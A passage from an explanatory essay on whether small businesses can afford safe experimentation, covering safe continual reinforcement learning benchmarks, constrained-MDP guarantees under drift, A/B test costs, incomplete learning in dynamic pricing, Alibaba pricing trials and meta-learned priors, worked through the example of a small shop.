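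Under the second condition, the agent can trade reward against safety. Regret and violation can both grow as M^(3/4), or regret can grow more slowly, as M^(2/3), if violation grows faster, as M^(5/6).

Two features make this guarantee unsuitable for high-stakes work. First, the violation measure lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, like the weak sum in the section on constrained reinforcement learning. Ding and Lavaei defend it with the example of supply and demand that only have to balance in the long run, which is reasonable for a warehouse but not for a robot that might hurt someone. Second, the algorithm restarts at regular intervals, resetting its policy so that it chooses every action with equal probability. This ensures that it explores after a change, but the shop would periodically pick its prices at random, including prices already known to be ruinous.

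Later work allows the constraints to change without limit. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2009 impossibility result by Mannor and colleagues. If an adversary chooses the constraints, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation, even with a single state. Regret is measured against the best fixed policy that would have met the constraints overall.

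Stradi and colleagues keep the guarantee on violation and relax the one on reward. Their algorithm's violation grows as √T over T episodes, but it only has to match a fraction α of the reward that the best unconstrained policy would earn, where

α = ρ/(1 + ρ).

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures the margin by which the safest policy stays within the limits at its worst moment in the worst episode. At ρ = 1, the agent is guaranteed only half the best reward, and at ρ = 0.1 only about 9%. If the best price earns $336 a day, 9% is about $30, far less than the shop's fixed costs. The violation measure again allows cancellation when constraints change arbitrarily, and the proof assumes that the rules for moving from one state to the next stay fixed.

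These are worst-case results, and real customers aren't adversaries. But the results show why guarantees for a fixed environment don't automatically carry over to a changing one. The agent needs to know how fast the environment can change, have a comfortable safety margin, or accept much less reward.

### A benchmark for safety and memory

In most safety proofs, forgetting is a way to handle drift, but researchers in continual learning usually consider it a failure. A neural network often loses its ability to do an old task when it learns a new one, which they call catastrophic forgetting. An agent in changing conditions needs to discard what is out of date and still remember what will be useful when old conditions return.

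Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested safety and memory together in a benchmark published in April 2026. It has three simulated settings:

- **A running cheetah.** A two-legged robot earns reward for running forward but has a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps it loses its front or back leg, or gets it back, through a sequence of eight stages.
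- **A crawling ant.** A four-legged robot follows the same sequence with a lower speed limit, and loses two legs at a time.
- **A robot arm.** The arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the three tasks. Each stage lasts two million steps. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost depends on how far the arm tips it.

Coursey and colleagues compared eight algorithms. PPO is a standard method with no safety limit and no protection against forgetting. Three methods enforce a limit on expected cost: constrained policy optimization (CPO), an ordinary Lagrangian method and one with PID control. Two others only protect memory. Experience replay mixes old data into each update, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to the parts of the network that mattered for earlier tasks. It adds to the training loss

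the sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (θ − θ*)²,

where θ is a weight's present value, θ* is its value at the end of an earlier task and F measures how strongly the earlier policy depended on it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The last two algorithms are the researchers' own attempts to combine safety with memory. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC does not change the reward but lowers F for behaviour that had a high cost, so the network can forget unsafe behaviour more easily.

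The table gives averages over five random seeds and all tasks. "Forgetting" is the drop in performance when the robot returns to a task, as a share of what it had gained by learning. "Cost" is the total cost accumulated while training on a task, averaged over visits.

| Method | Cheetah reward | Cheetah forgetting | Cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant forgetting | Ant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
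| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| PID Lagrangian | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
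| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost for both robots. With the cheetah, its cost was 95% lower than PPO's and its reward was 22% lower. Its advantage over CPO there is uncertain because the standard deviation of its cost, 452, was larger than the mean. The result for the ant is clearer. Experience replay had a fairly low cost because its robots barely learned to run, so they seldom broke the speed limit. It also ran out of memory in the other two settings.

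Low forgetting on the ant doesn't mean much either, because most methods were still improving near the end of the sequence and had little to forget. CPO, which learned faster, forgot more.

The robot arm was much harder.

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| Lagrangian | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| PID Lagrangian | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
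| EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

The safest method almost never completed a task, and Safe EWC succeeded only 14% of the time. Every method that succeeded more often than Safe EWC had a safety cost of at least 68,818. Safety costs varied widely (PPO's standard deviation was 245,724), so small differences between methods probably mean little.

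The most worrying result for high-stakes use is that CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm switched from the tap to the button, although the mug and the rule about it stayed the same. They rose sharply again the second time it switched to the button. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as CPO forgetting its safety constraint when the reward changes. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but its arm rarely reached the button and so had fewer chances to hit the mug. The training curves for CPO, EWC and Safe EWC also show violations rising at the start of each new task. An average over a million steps can hide a short spike that is enough to destroy a real machine.

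Cost-Fisher EWC let the network forget unsafe behaviour, but safety costs stayed about as high as with ordinary EWC. Unsafe actions still earned more reward, and nothing stopped the agent from learning them again.

In a further test, the researchers moved Safe EWC's cost penalty from the reward to the training loss and reported figures identical to those for EWC with no penalty. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. More likely, the recorded cost is a constant in the loss, so it can't change the direction of an update whatever its size.

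The benchmark is easier than real use in several ways. The robots are simulated, and each setting runs in episodes, so the environment resets before each new attempt. The agents know exactly when a task changes, which EWC needs. The constraints are soft, so violations count against an agent but don't end the episode. Coursey and colleagues expect subtler drift to require less adaptation but to be harder to detect. The eight algorithms had trouble even with these advantages, which is stronger evidence about how current methods would perform in real use than success would have been.

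### Forecasting the change

If violations are worst just after a change, an agent might do better by preparing for it. In May 2026, Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* proposed LILAC+, a method that estimates the present conditions, or "context", predicts the next ones and tightens the safety rules in advance. In a simulated driving task, a car merges onto a motorway while traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise change. If LILAC+ predicts dense traffic, it requires larger gaps between cars.

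It also divides a total safety budget into limits for single steps. The limit for the next step is

(budget left / steps left) × 1/(1 + αR + β × max(0, ρ − 1)).

R is the predicted risk, α and β are constants, and ρ is the predicted speed of change divided by the fastest change from which the agent has recently recovered. If the shop could still afford to lose $900 over the next 90 days, its basic limit would be $10 a day. If a risky period were coming and the terms after the 1 added up to 1, the limit would be $5 a day.

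| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

LILAC+ had about two-thirds fewer violations than fixed constraints and earned 8% less reward. But fixed constraints had removed 97% of the violations, so most of the reduction came from having constraints at all. The method also gets the current context directly from the simulator. A shop would have to work out for itself that a rival had opened or customers had become poorer, which is often the hardest part.

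In a second proposal, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Tomashevskiy argues that a situation can be unsafe simply because conditions will change faster than the agent can adapt. The method estimates the context from recent experience instead of reading it from the simulator. It then compares the predicted change with past changes from which the agent has recovered. If the predicted change is larger, the method penalizes risky actions, and a shield blocks actions above a stricter risk limit.

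The tests used the same driving task, with ten random seeds. The table shows the share of steps with a violation in the first 1,000 steps after a change, in the worst 1,000 steps of the run, and between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change.

| Method | After a change | Worst period | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
| Penalty only | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
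| Both | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

The combination did best just after a change, but its lead over the shield alone was small, and their confidence intervals overlap. The shield alone did best on the other two measures.

These figures are weak evidence about recovery, however. The context had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so the "first 1,000 steps after a change" contained about 500 further changes. Some figures also don't fit their definitions. An average over 1,000-step periods can't be higher than the worst such period, but when the penalty or the shield is used alone, the rate after a change is higher than the rate in the worst period. The paper doesn't fully analyze task performance, so it is unclear how much the extra safety reduced driving ability.

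Forecasts should help most with changes that follow a pattern. An agent that has seen several Decembers could prepare for the next one, but it has no such history for a new competitor or a sudden rise in rent. It would help if the agent acted cautiously whenever the forecast was uncertain, but a shop with a margin of $20 a day can't afford to be cautious all the time.

### What evidence would settle it

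A convincing test would run each agent continuously, with no resets and no announcement of changes. It would include sudden changes, slow drift and the return of old conditions. Researchers would report every safety violation from the first step after a change, without letting safe periods offset unsafe ones, and would end the run at the first ruinous mistake. They would also compare each agent with a simple fixed policy, because the agent's risks are justified only if it performs better than that policy.

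Such a test needs many more runs than researchers have done so far. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of ruin per change is below 1% would take about 300 independent changes without a failure. The cheetah test had 35 changes, so even no failures would only show that the chance was below about 8%. Ten drone flights without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to 26%.

Evidence is also missing on how fast conditions change for small firms. TVSafeOpt and the constrained MDP methods need a limit on this rate, and nobody can choose between the approaches without a rough estimate of it. Daily sales from a few hundred shops that kept their prices fixed for a couple of years would help. If earnings usually drift by less than the 40 cents a day that the shop can tolerate, certificates that expire could work. If most change comes in sudden jumps, any daily limit high enough to be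 true would be too loose to be useful, and the shop would do better to detect changes quickly and keep enough cash to survive until it detects them.

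## What experiments cost a small business

The second question dividing the five approaches is whether a small firm can afford to explore at all. Even if no experiment could ruin the shop, each would cost money, because some customers get the worse option while the owner learns which one is worse. A large company hardly notices this cost, but a shop that earns $20 a day could lose most of its profit to it.

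### How many visitors a test needs

The simplest experiment is an A/B test, which gives some visitors option A and others option B and compares the results. Suppose the shop keeps its price at $14 but considers a new way of displaying the item. With the current display, 30% of visitors buy. If the new display lowered that to 27%, the shop would earn $30 less a day, and its $20 daily profit would become a $10 loss.

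Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, give the standard formula for the number of visitors each option needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2s²/d²

Here s² is the variance of a single visitor's result and d is the difference the owner wants to detect. The two z values depend on how often the test may be wrong. For a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (known as 80% power), they are 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum squared and doubled is about 16. For a purchase that happens 30% of the time, s² is 0.3 × 0.7, so

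n = 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03² = 3,733.

Two options need 7,467 visitors, which takes the shop 75 days. A website with a million visitors a day needs 11 minutes.

If the new display is worse, half the visitors see it during the test, and the shop loses $15 a day, or $1,125 of the $1,500 it would otherwise have earned over 75 days. If the new display is better by the same amount, the shop gives up $1,125 by showing the old one to the other half. The regret is the same in both cases, but only a worse display leaves the shop with less than it would have earned without the test.

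A website that earns $10 a sale and has a million visitors a day pays about the same $1,125, because its test uses the same number of visitors. A test is therefore close to a fixed cost. It is a heavy burden for small firms because they apply the result to far fewer visitors, only 100 a day in the shop's case.

The cost depends strongly on the size of the difference:

| Difference in the share who buy | Visitors per option | Days for the shop | Loss if the new option is worse |
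|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 33,600 | 672 | $3,400 |
| 3 points | 3,733 | 75 | $1,100 |
| 6 points | 933 | 19 | $560 |
| 10 points | 336 | 7 | $340 |

Doubling the difference doubles the loss per visitor but cuts the number of visitors to a quarter, so the total loss halves.

These figures are slightly optimistic for a street shop. The shop can't easily show two displays at once, so it would have to alternate them between days. The formula assumes that visitors decide independently, but visitors on the same day share the same weather and local events, so the shop would need more visitors than the formula gives.

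### When the answer goes out of date

Because of drift, the shop has to keep testing. Suppose customers' tastes change about once a year, and each change cuts the current display's earnings by $30 a day, which some new display would recover. Let C be the cost of a test, g how much more the better option earns per day, Y the average number of days between changes, and τ the number of days between tests.

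Testing costs C/τ a day. A change is equally likely to come at any point between two tests, so the shop waits τ/2 days on average before it looks for a better option. That delay costs g × τ/2 once every Y days. The total per day is

C/τ + g × τ/(2Y).

The first part falls as τ grows and the second part rises. The sum is smallest when they are equal, at

τ = √(2CY/g) = √(2 × 1,125 × 365 / 30) ≈ 165 days.

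Testing and delay then cost about $6.80 a day each, or about $13.60 of the $20 daily profit together. This total is the shop's average dynamic regret. The shop would also be testing on 75 of every 165 days.

The formula is approximate because it assumes that the owner always knows which new option to try and that every test result is correct. A real owner may try several poor ideas before finding a good one, which raises the cost, but can also reduce it by stopping a test early when the new option is doing very badly.

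Refusing to test is worse, because after the first change the shop earns $270 a day and loses $10, and it keeps losing money until something else changes.

The better option is worth $300,000 a day to the large website, so by the same formula the site should test every 1.7 days, at a total cost of about $1,360 a day. If its profit per visitor is the same as the shop's, it makes $200,000 a day and spends 0.7% of that on learning, compared with 68% for the shop. In general, this share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visitors.

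The size of the changes doesn't affect the total. If each change were worth $100 a day instead of $30, a test would cost only about $340, but each day of delay would cost more, and the total would still be about $13.60 a day. More frequent changes would raise it. With two changes a year, the total is about $19 a day, which is nearly all the profit.

### Why a sensible seller may stop learning

Economists have studied this problem since Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller's choice of price as a bandit problem. Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, and showed that the answer is generally no. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute this to the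 opportunity cost of experiments. A rational seller stops testing once they expect another test to cost more than it will bring in, even though the current price may be wrong.

Rothschild's seller chose from a fixed list of prices. McLennan found in 1984 that learning can also stop when the seller may charge any price in a range, and called this "incomplete learning". The shop could stop learning in the same way. Suppose it loses either two or five of its 30 buyers for every dollar it adds to the $14 price, and the owner thinks two is twice as likely as five. The owner then expects to lose three buyers per dollar on average, which makes $14 the best price. But at $14 the shop has 30 buyers in both cases, so the owner can never tell from its sales which is true. If the shop loses two buyers per dollar, the best price is $16.50 and the owner gives up $12.50 a day by charging $14. If it loses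 five, the best price is $12 and the owner gives up $20 a day.

Harrison and colleagues call $14 in such a case an uninformative price. They show that the common business practice of estimating demand and then charging whatever looks best can settle on such a price. Two modified versions of the practice avoid this problem, and their expected loss, compared with a seller who knew the demand from the start, stays below a fixed amount however many customers arrive. The proof assumes that only two demand curves are possible and that demand never changes.

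The shop could escape cheaply. At $16.50, 25 people a day would buy in one case and about 17 or 18 in the other, so two days of sales would usually be enough to tell the cases apart, at a cost of at most about $160. A patient owner should run the test. The argument for stopping is stronger when demand could take many shapes, or when the owner needs money now and cares little about earnings years away. McLennan's result depends on the seller discounting the future.

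In *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, Keller and Rady (1999) study a seller whose demand curve changes at random. They find that the best policy takes one of two very different forms. The seller either experiments boldly and tracks the changes well, or experiments moderately, tracks them poorly and eventually becomes trapped in a limited set of actions. Which policy is best depends on how much the seller discounts the future and how often demand changes, and a small difference in either can change the answer. An owner who is short of cash discounts the future heavily and so has less reason to pay for information, which probably makes the moderate policy more likely.

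Customers may also hide how much they are willing to pay. Loginova and Taylor model a seller with one repeat customer, who may turn down a price worth paying in order to keep later prices low. The seller's best choice is often a price that reveals nothing about what the customer would pay. Such refusals could be a serious problem for a small manufacturer with three large customers, though hardly for a shop with hundreds of anonymous visitors.

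### Changing the price only a few times

Many sellers could experiment with prices but don't. Keskin and Zeevi (2014) note that banks can quote each applicant for a consumer loan a different interest rate, yet often keep the rate fixed for long periods. A small shop has further reasons to keep its prices fixed, such as the work of relabelling stock and the risk of annoying regular customers.

Theory suggests that a few price changes can be enough for an owner who doesn't want to make many. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2017), in *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation*, allow at most m price changes over T periods. Their policy's regret grows as the logarithm of T taken m times. Over 365 days, taking the logarithm once gives 5.9 and taking it twice gives 1.8, so, ignoring constants, the second price change cuts regret by more than two-thirds. They also tried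 the policy at Groupon, a large marketplace for daily deals, and report a significant effect on revenue and bookings.

The guarantee assumes that the true demand curve is on a short list the seller already has. According to *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the Groupon list came from sorting historical demand data into groups. A shop that has always charged $14 has no such history, and any list the owner wrote from memory would not account for the rival across the street in the earlier example of a misleading simulator.

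Malladi (2025), in *Guarantees in Price Experimentation*, assumes much less. The firm knows little about the shape of its demand and wants the highest profit it can guarantee. The best rule is to set each price as if demand were a straight line through the last price and quantity, with customers as sensitive to price as they could be. If the shop's owner is sure that an extra dollar drives away at most 2.5 buyers a day, the first price under this rule is $15. Even in the worst case, 27.5 people a day buy at that price and the shop earns $302.50, slightly more than before. Prices and profits then rise step by step.

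This rule is attractive to a shop that can't afford a loss, but it works only if demand persists and the owner knows how much the shop sells at each price. Daily sales are so noisy that the owner would need many months at each step to be sure of the average.

A business can also limit its losses by making small changes. *Localized Exploration in Contextual Dynamic Pricing Achieves Dimension-Free Regret* (Chai, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first alternates between two extreme prices to get a rough estimate of demand. It then moves the price slightly up or down around the one that looks best, and finally stops experimenting. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the revenue lost in the middle stage grows with the square of the price change, so small changes cost very little per day.

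For the shop, however, small price changes cost less per day but take much longer to give an answer. Suppose the shop loses two buyers for each dollar it adds to the price. Compared with charging $14, alternating between $13.50 and $14.50 costs an average of $0.50 a day, while alternating between $12 and $16 costs $8 a day. To estimate the loss of buyers per dollar to within half a buyer either way, the shop needs about three and a half years with the small changes or 81 days with the large ones. The total cost is about $650 in both cases, because the daily cost and the information gained each day both grow with the square of the price change. A shop in a stable market could choose either, but if tastes change every year, only the larger changes give an answer before they change again.

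Both kinds of test are harder to interpret if customers compare each price with earlier ones, as in Rawat's simulated market. Kazerouni and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Price with Reference Effects*, argue that the seller may then have to test sequences of prices instead of single prices. In their simplest model, where customers remember the last n prices, the seller has to estimate 2 + n(n + 1)/2 numbers, which is 3 if customers remember one price and 30 if they remember seven. Their method plans a whole selling season at a time and improves from one season to the next, so a shop with two seasons a year would have only 20 attempts in ten years.

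### Smaller tests for smaller markets

The calculations so far have used the standards of scientific research, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Feit and Berman argue that these are the wrong standards for a business. If two displays sell equally well, a false alarm costs nothing, because the shop earns the same with either one. The formula also leaves out how many customers the decision will affect, so it can give a sample size larger than the whole market.

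They instead choose the test size that maximises expected profit over the test and everything after it. The firm tests two options on n customers each, then gives the winner to everyone else, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Let N be the total number of customers and σ the typical spread between the average results of options of this kind. The best size is

n = √(N/4 × (s/σ)² + (0.75 × (s/σ)²)²) − 0.75 × (s/σ)².

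The test size grows at most with the square root of the market size, N, so a small market needs only a small test. It also grows more slowly with noise than the size given by the standard formula.

Feit and Berman estimated σ from 2,101 past website tests and planned a new test for 100,000 visitors. Their formula gave a sample size of 2,284 visitors per group, compared with 18,468 for a standard test designed to detect a 2% improvement. The smaller test picked the worse page 10.0% of the time and the larger one 3.6%. But the smaller test led to 476 more clicks overall, because most of its mistakes happened when the pages were almost equally good, and far fewer visitors saw the worse page during the test. A bandit algorithm that adjusted after every visitor gained only another 136 clicks, so a small firm loses little by running a single simple test.

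Suppose the shop must choose between two new displays and will use the winner for the rest of the year, so N is 36,500. With Feit and Berman's σ of 3 percentage points, each display needs 1,295 visitors, and the test takes 26 days instead of 75. The shop picks the worse display about 13% of the time, compared with 8% for the longer test, but can expect to earn about $500 more over the year. If tastes changed every month, N would be 3,000 and the best test would take six days.

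Shorter tests also reduce the cost of keeping up with drift. A 26-day test costs about $390 if the displays differ by three points. At that cost, the earlier formula gives a test every 97 days and a total cost of about $8 a day, compared with $13.60 before. With the shorter test, the shop would pick the worse display about 5% of the time, which adds roughly $1.50 a day. With that included, the shop keeps about half its profit.

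The method has two weaknesses for a small firm. It requires a value for σ, which usually comes from past tests, and the firm has never run any. It also maximises average profit and ignores the risk of running out of cash.

### What happened in the field

Noise can prevent even large firms from measuring the return on their advertising. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, studied 25 experiments in which large US retailers and brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million on digital advertising. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a firm can't tell whether a campaign lost half its money or made a good profit. According to a World Bank blog post, only ten of the 25 experiments had enough data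 to detect any effect on customers, and only three had enough to distinguish a 0% return from a 50% return.

Advertising is hard to test because purchases vary enormously from person to person, while an advertisement costs very little per person. For one of these advertisers, Feit and Berman report average sales of $10.36 per person, with a standard deviation of $103.77, and an advertising cost of about 9 cents per person. At a 50% profit margin, the advertisements had to raise sales by about 19 cents per person to pay for themselves. A standard test would need 4.8 million people in each group to detect that increase. At 100 people a day, the shop would need about 262 years to run it.

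Feit and Berman's formula gives a sample size of only 11,391 people per group in this case, which looks too low. They had no data on the effects of the advertisements, so they set σ at $4.40, which is how much average sales varied between campaigns. This implies that an advertisement costing 9 cents often changes sales by several dollars. If σ were 19 cents, their formula would give about 129,000 people per group in a market of a million. A small business that advertises online will therefore seldom find out from its own sales whether the advertisements pay for themselves.

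Pricing tests have produced clearer results, at least for a very large seller. *Dynamic Pricing on E-Commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes Alibaba's trial on Tmall, in which an agent priced 500 luxury products and managers priced 2,000 similar ones during a 15-day clearance sale. Before the sale, the two groups had earned the same profit per visitor. During it, the agent's products made a profit on average, while the managers' products made a loss because the managers cut prices below cost.

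The agent also sold below cost on one day of the sale and made higher profits in the days that followed. Alibaba could treat that day's loss as an investment because it had many other products and plenty of cash. The owner of a single shop would have found it much harder to let the agent continue.

In a second test, on everyday goods, the agent priced 1,000 products and the managers priced 3,000. Revenue per visitor rose from the same time a year earlier, and the increase was about five times as large for the agent's products as for the managers'. The following month, a version of the agent that could choose any price within a range achieved an increase about six times as large as the managers'.

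Liu and colleagues warn that even a slightly wrong price can quickly cause a large loss, so they first trained Alibaba's agent on past sales and kept its prices within each product's past price range. For the everyday goods, they had 60 days of records for more than 40,000 products, or about 2.4 million records, while the shop would have 60 records. They also acknowledge that products with few sales may not provide enough data, because the agent learned about each product separately.

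Products with few visitors are common even at Alibaba. Miao and colleagues found that 21.6% of nearly 75,000 products in Tmall's supermarket had fewer than ten visitors a day, and 14.3% had two or fewer. The 75-day display test would take two years at ten visitors a day and ten years at two visitors a day. Miao and colleagues instead combined data from products with similar demand and tested this pricing method on 40 products for 30 days. Revenue rose 10.14% relative to products under Alibaba's usual pricing. Alibaba did not measure profit, though, and a price cut can raise revenue while reducing profit.

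Evidence on young firms is more encouraging but less certain. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022) followed technology start-ups, relatively few of which adopted A/B testing software. Those that did performed 30% to 100% better after a year of use. Firms chose whether to adopt the software, so those already improving may have been more likely to do so. The benefit seems to have come partly from testing new products and abandoning bad ideas sooner, not only from small changes to a web page. A start-up with investors' money and room to grow can also gain far more from one good idea than a local shop can.

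At the other extreme, some software companies now train models continuously on their users' behaviour. Cursor, an AI code editor, reported in September 2025 that its model for suggesting the next edit handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company released new versions to users many times a day and rewarded the model according to whether users accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. At that volume, 7,467 observations arrive in less than two seconds, and a bad suggestion wastes only a moment of a user's time. The shop has far less data, and its mistakes are more serious.

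### What a small firm can afford

The shop's $20,000 may also be more than a typical firm of its size has. The JPMorgan Chase Institute reported in 2016 that the median US small business held enough cash to cover 27 days of its usual spending, and that a quarter held less than 13 days' worth. The shop spends $400 a day, including $120 on stock, so its cash would last 50 days. With the median reserve it would have $10,800, and with 13 days' worth only $5,200. A failed 75-day test would reduce its profit by $1,125, which is 10% of the first amount and 22% of the second. The shop would still earn $375 during the test, so its cash wouldn't fall, but it would add much less to its reserve. The institute's figures are a decade old, but a test costs the same however much cash a firm has, so the loss is always proportionally largest for firms with the smallest reserves.

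The best counterargument is that small firms should test big changes and stop trying to prove the effects of small ones. The shop can detect a ten-point fall in the share of buyers within a week, for about $340. It also doesn't need statistical significance, because it only has to pick the option that is more likely to be better. An owner who switches to a new supplier's product for a week and checks sales is doing roughly what Feit and Berman recommend.

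This reply is largely right about the cost of a single test but weaker about the benefits. A shop open for years has probably already made most of the changes that would obviously help. Few of the remaining ideas will raise the share of visitors who buy by ten percentage points, though many could lower it by that much. Large companies make much of their progress through small improvements that add up, but a firm with 100 visitors a day can't detect improvements that small.

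Large changes are also more likely to do lasting harm. A one-week test at $25 can't show how many regular customers it has driven away for good. The owner should prefer large changes that are easy to reverse, such as a new display or an extra product on the counter, and be more careful with price changes.

A firm that is already losing money has to weigh the cost of testing against the risk of closing. Suppose the shop has only 80 visitors a day, so it loses $40 a day. Without any tests, it will run out of cash and close in 500 days unless sales happen to improve. To break even, it must raise the share of visitors who buy by five percentage points. Testing for a difference that large takes 34 days, and if the new option turns out to be five points worse, the test costs $672 on top of the ordinary losses. The shop can afford nine such failures before its cash runs out. If one idea in ten really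 adds five points, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, the owner has about a 53% chance of finding one in time.

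## Whether knowledge from elsewhere can replace experiments

An owner who can afford only nine failed tests would do better to start from what other shops have learned by trying their own displays and prices. A language model also contains a great deal of general knowledge about retailing. If a small firm could borrow enough of this knowledge, it might hardly need to experiment. The five approaches also differ in how much they rely on outside knowledge. A safe set grows mainly from the firm's own results, while training in a simulator assumes that knowledge gathered elsewhere will hold for the firm.

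### Sharing the cost of a test

The 75-day display test from the previous section needs 7,467 visitors, but they don't all have to visit the same shop. If twenty similar shops in different towns ran the test together, they would finish in under four days. If the new display were worse, each would lose about $56 instead of $1,125. They would also notice a change that affected them all sooner. One shop needs about 20 days of sales to detect a fall in average earnings from $300 to $270, and twenty shops collect that much data in a day.

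Real shops are similar rather than identical, so each still needs some evidence of its own. Meta-learning, which means using many related problems to learn a new one faster, offers a way to decide how much. Bastani, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Meta Dynamic Pricing*, apply it to a seller who introduces many related products one after another. In the simplest version of their model, each product's demand is

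demand = a + b × price + noise,

where a and b differ between products but come from one bell curve that all the products share. Their agent uses Thompson sampling, which needs a prior: a starting belief about a and b, with an average and a spread. Nobody tells the agent the right prior, so it estimates one as it goes.

1. Price the first products using a deliberately vague prior, and try some random prices at the start of each.
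2. Estimate a and b for those products, then calculate their average and spread.
3. Widen the spread to allow for errors in step 2.
4. Use the result as the prior for the next product, and update it after each one.

The value of a prior depends on how much the products or shops differ. In the previous section, the shop had to alternate between $12 and $16 for 81 days to estimate, to within half a buyer, how many buyers it loses for each extra dollar it charges. Suppose the owner learns that similar shops lose two buyers per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of s between shops. The shop's daily sales have a variance of 21 and its test prices are $2 either side of their midpoint, so this knowledge is equivalent to 21/(2² × s²) = 5.25/s² days of testing.

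| Spread between shops (s) | Days of testing saved | Days still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 buyers | 58 | 23 |
| 0.5 buyers | 21 | 60 |
| 1 buyer | 5 | 76 |

Borrowed knowledge can also make things worse. Say s is 0.3, but this shop has a rival across the street and loses five buyers for each dollar added to the price. After 23 days of testing, the agent would typically estimate a loss of about 2.8 buyers per dollar and calculate that this was accurate to within half a buyer. It would then charge about $14.27 and earn $26 a day less than at the best price of $12. The owner would have done better to leave the price at $14. The agent would need about 290 days of testing to bring the actual error down to half a buyer.

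Step 3 is meant to limit this damage. With the spread widened to 1, the error would typically fall to half a buyer in about 26 days. The drawback is that a correct prior would then save only five days of testing instead of 58. In simulations by Bastani and colleagues, a version that skipped the widening did much worse on the early products, when its prior was least reliable.

They also measured how much sharing helps, using 700 simulated products, each priced 300 times. An agent that learned about every product separately had 39% more regret than one that already knew the spread of the shared prior and learned its average. The Second agent's regret was within about 6% of that of an agent that knew the whole prior from the start. The researchers then used 208,085 applications to an American online car lender, divided into 589 "products" by state, loan length and car type. Their full method,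 which also has to learn the spread, again learned faster than the alternatives, even though real borrowers may not follow a bell curve.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker when the agent has to learn the spread. Let d be the number of features that describe each sale and T the number of pricing decisions per product. If the agent knows the spread, it has a proven advantage over separate learning once there are more than about d products. If it doesn't, the threshold rises to about d⁴ × T² products. With one feature, a fashion site that changes each price ten times would need around 100 products, and a shop that sets prices daily for a year would need more than 133,000. These figures ignore constants and are probably far too pessimistic. In the 700-product simulation, the full method clearly beat separate learning, although the formula gives a threshold of 56 million products.

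### When the other firms are rivals

All of that evidence concerns a single seller, who benefits from every test wherever it takes place. But if one independent shop pays for a test and the others can copy the result, each would prefer to wait for another to go first.

Direct rivals have a further problem, because each one's sales depend on the other's price. Suppose the shop learns how many buyers it loses at $16 while the rival stays at $15. If the rival uses the same data and also moves to $16, the result no longer applies to either. Competitors who share their pricing plans may also break competition law.

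A shared prior therefore suits a franchise, or a supplier that serves shops in many towns. Even there, it covers only what the shops have in common. Pooled data from twenty shops would quickly show a national fall in spending, but a new competitor on one street would look like noise.

### A language model as borrowed experience

A shop that belongs to no such group can still pay to use a language model, which is trained on an enormous amount of text and can suggest suppliers, typical margins and seasonal products on its first day. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, usually stay fixed while it works. So any new information about a particular shop has to fit into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, or be saved in notes that it can reread later.

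In effect, the model is a very broad prior with no stated spread. Unlike Thompson sampling, it has no built-in rule for when to experiment, so only tests can show whether it explores sensibly during a task. Two trials in 2026 offer indirect evidence, since they measured money rather than exploration but required the models to find out what would sell.

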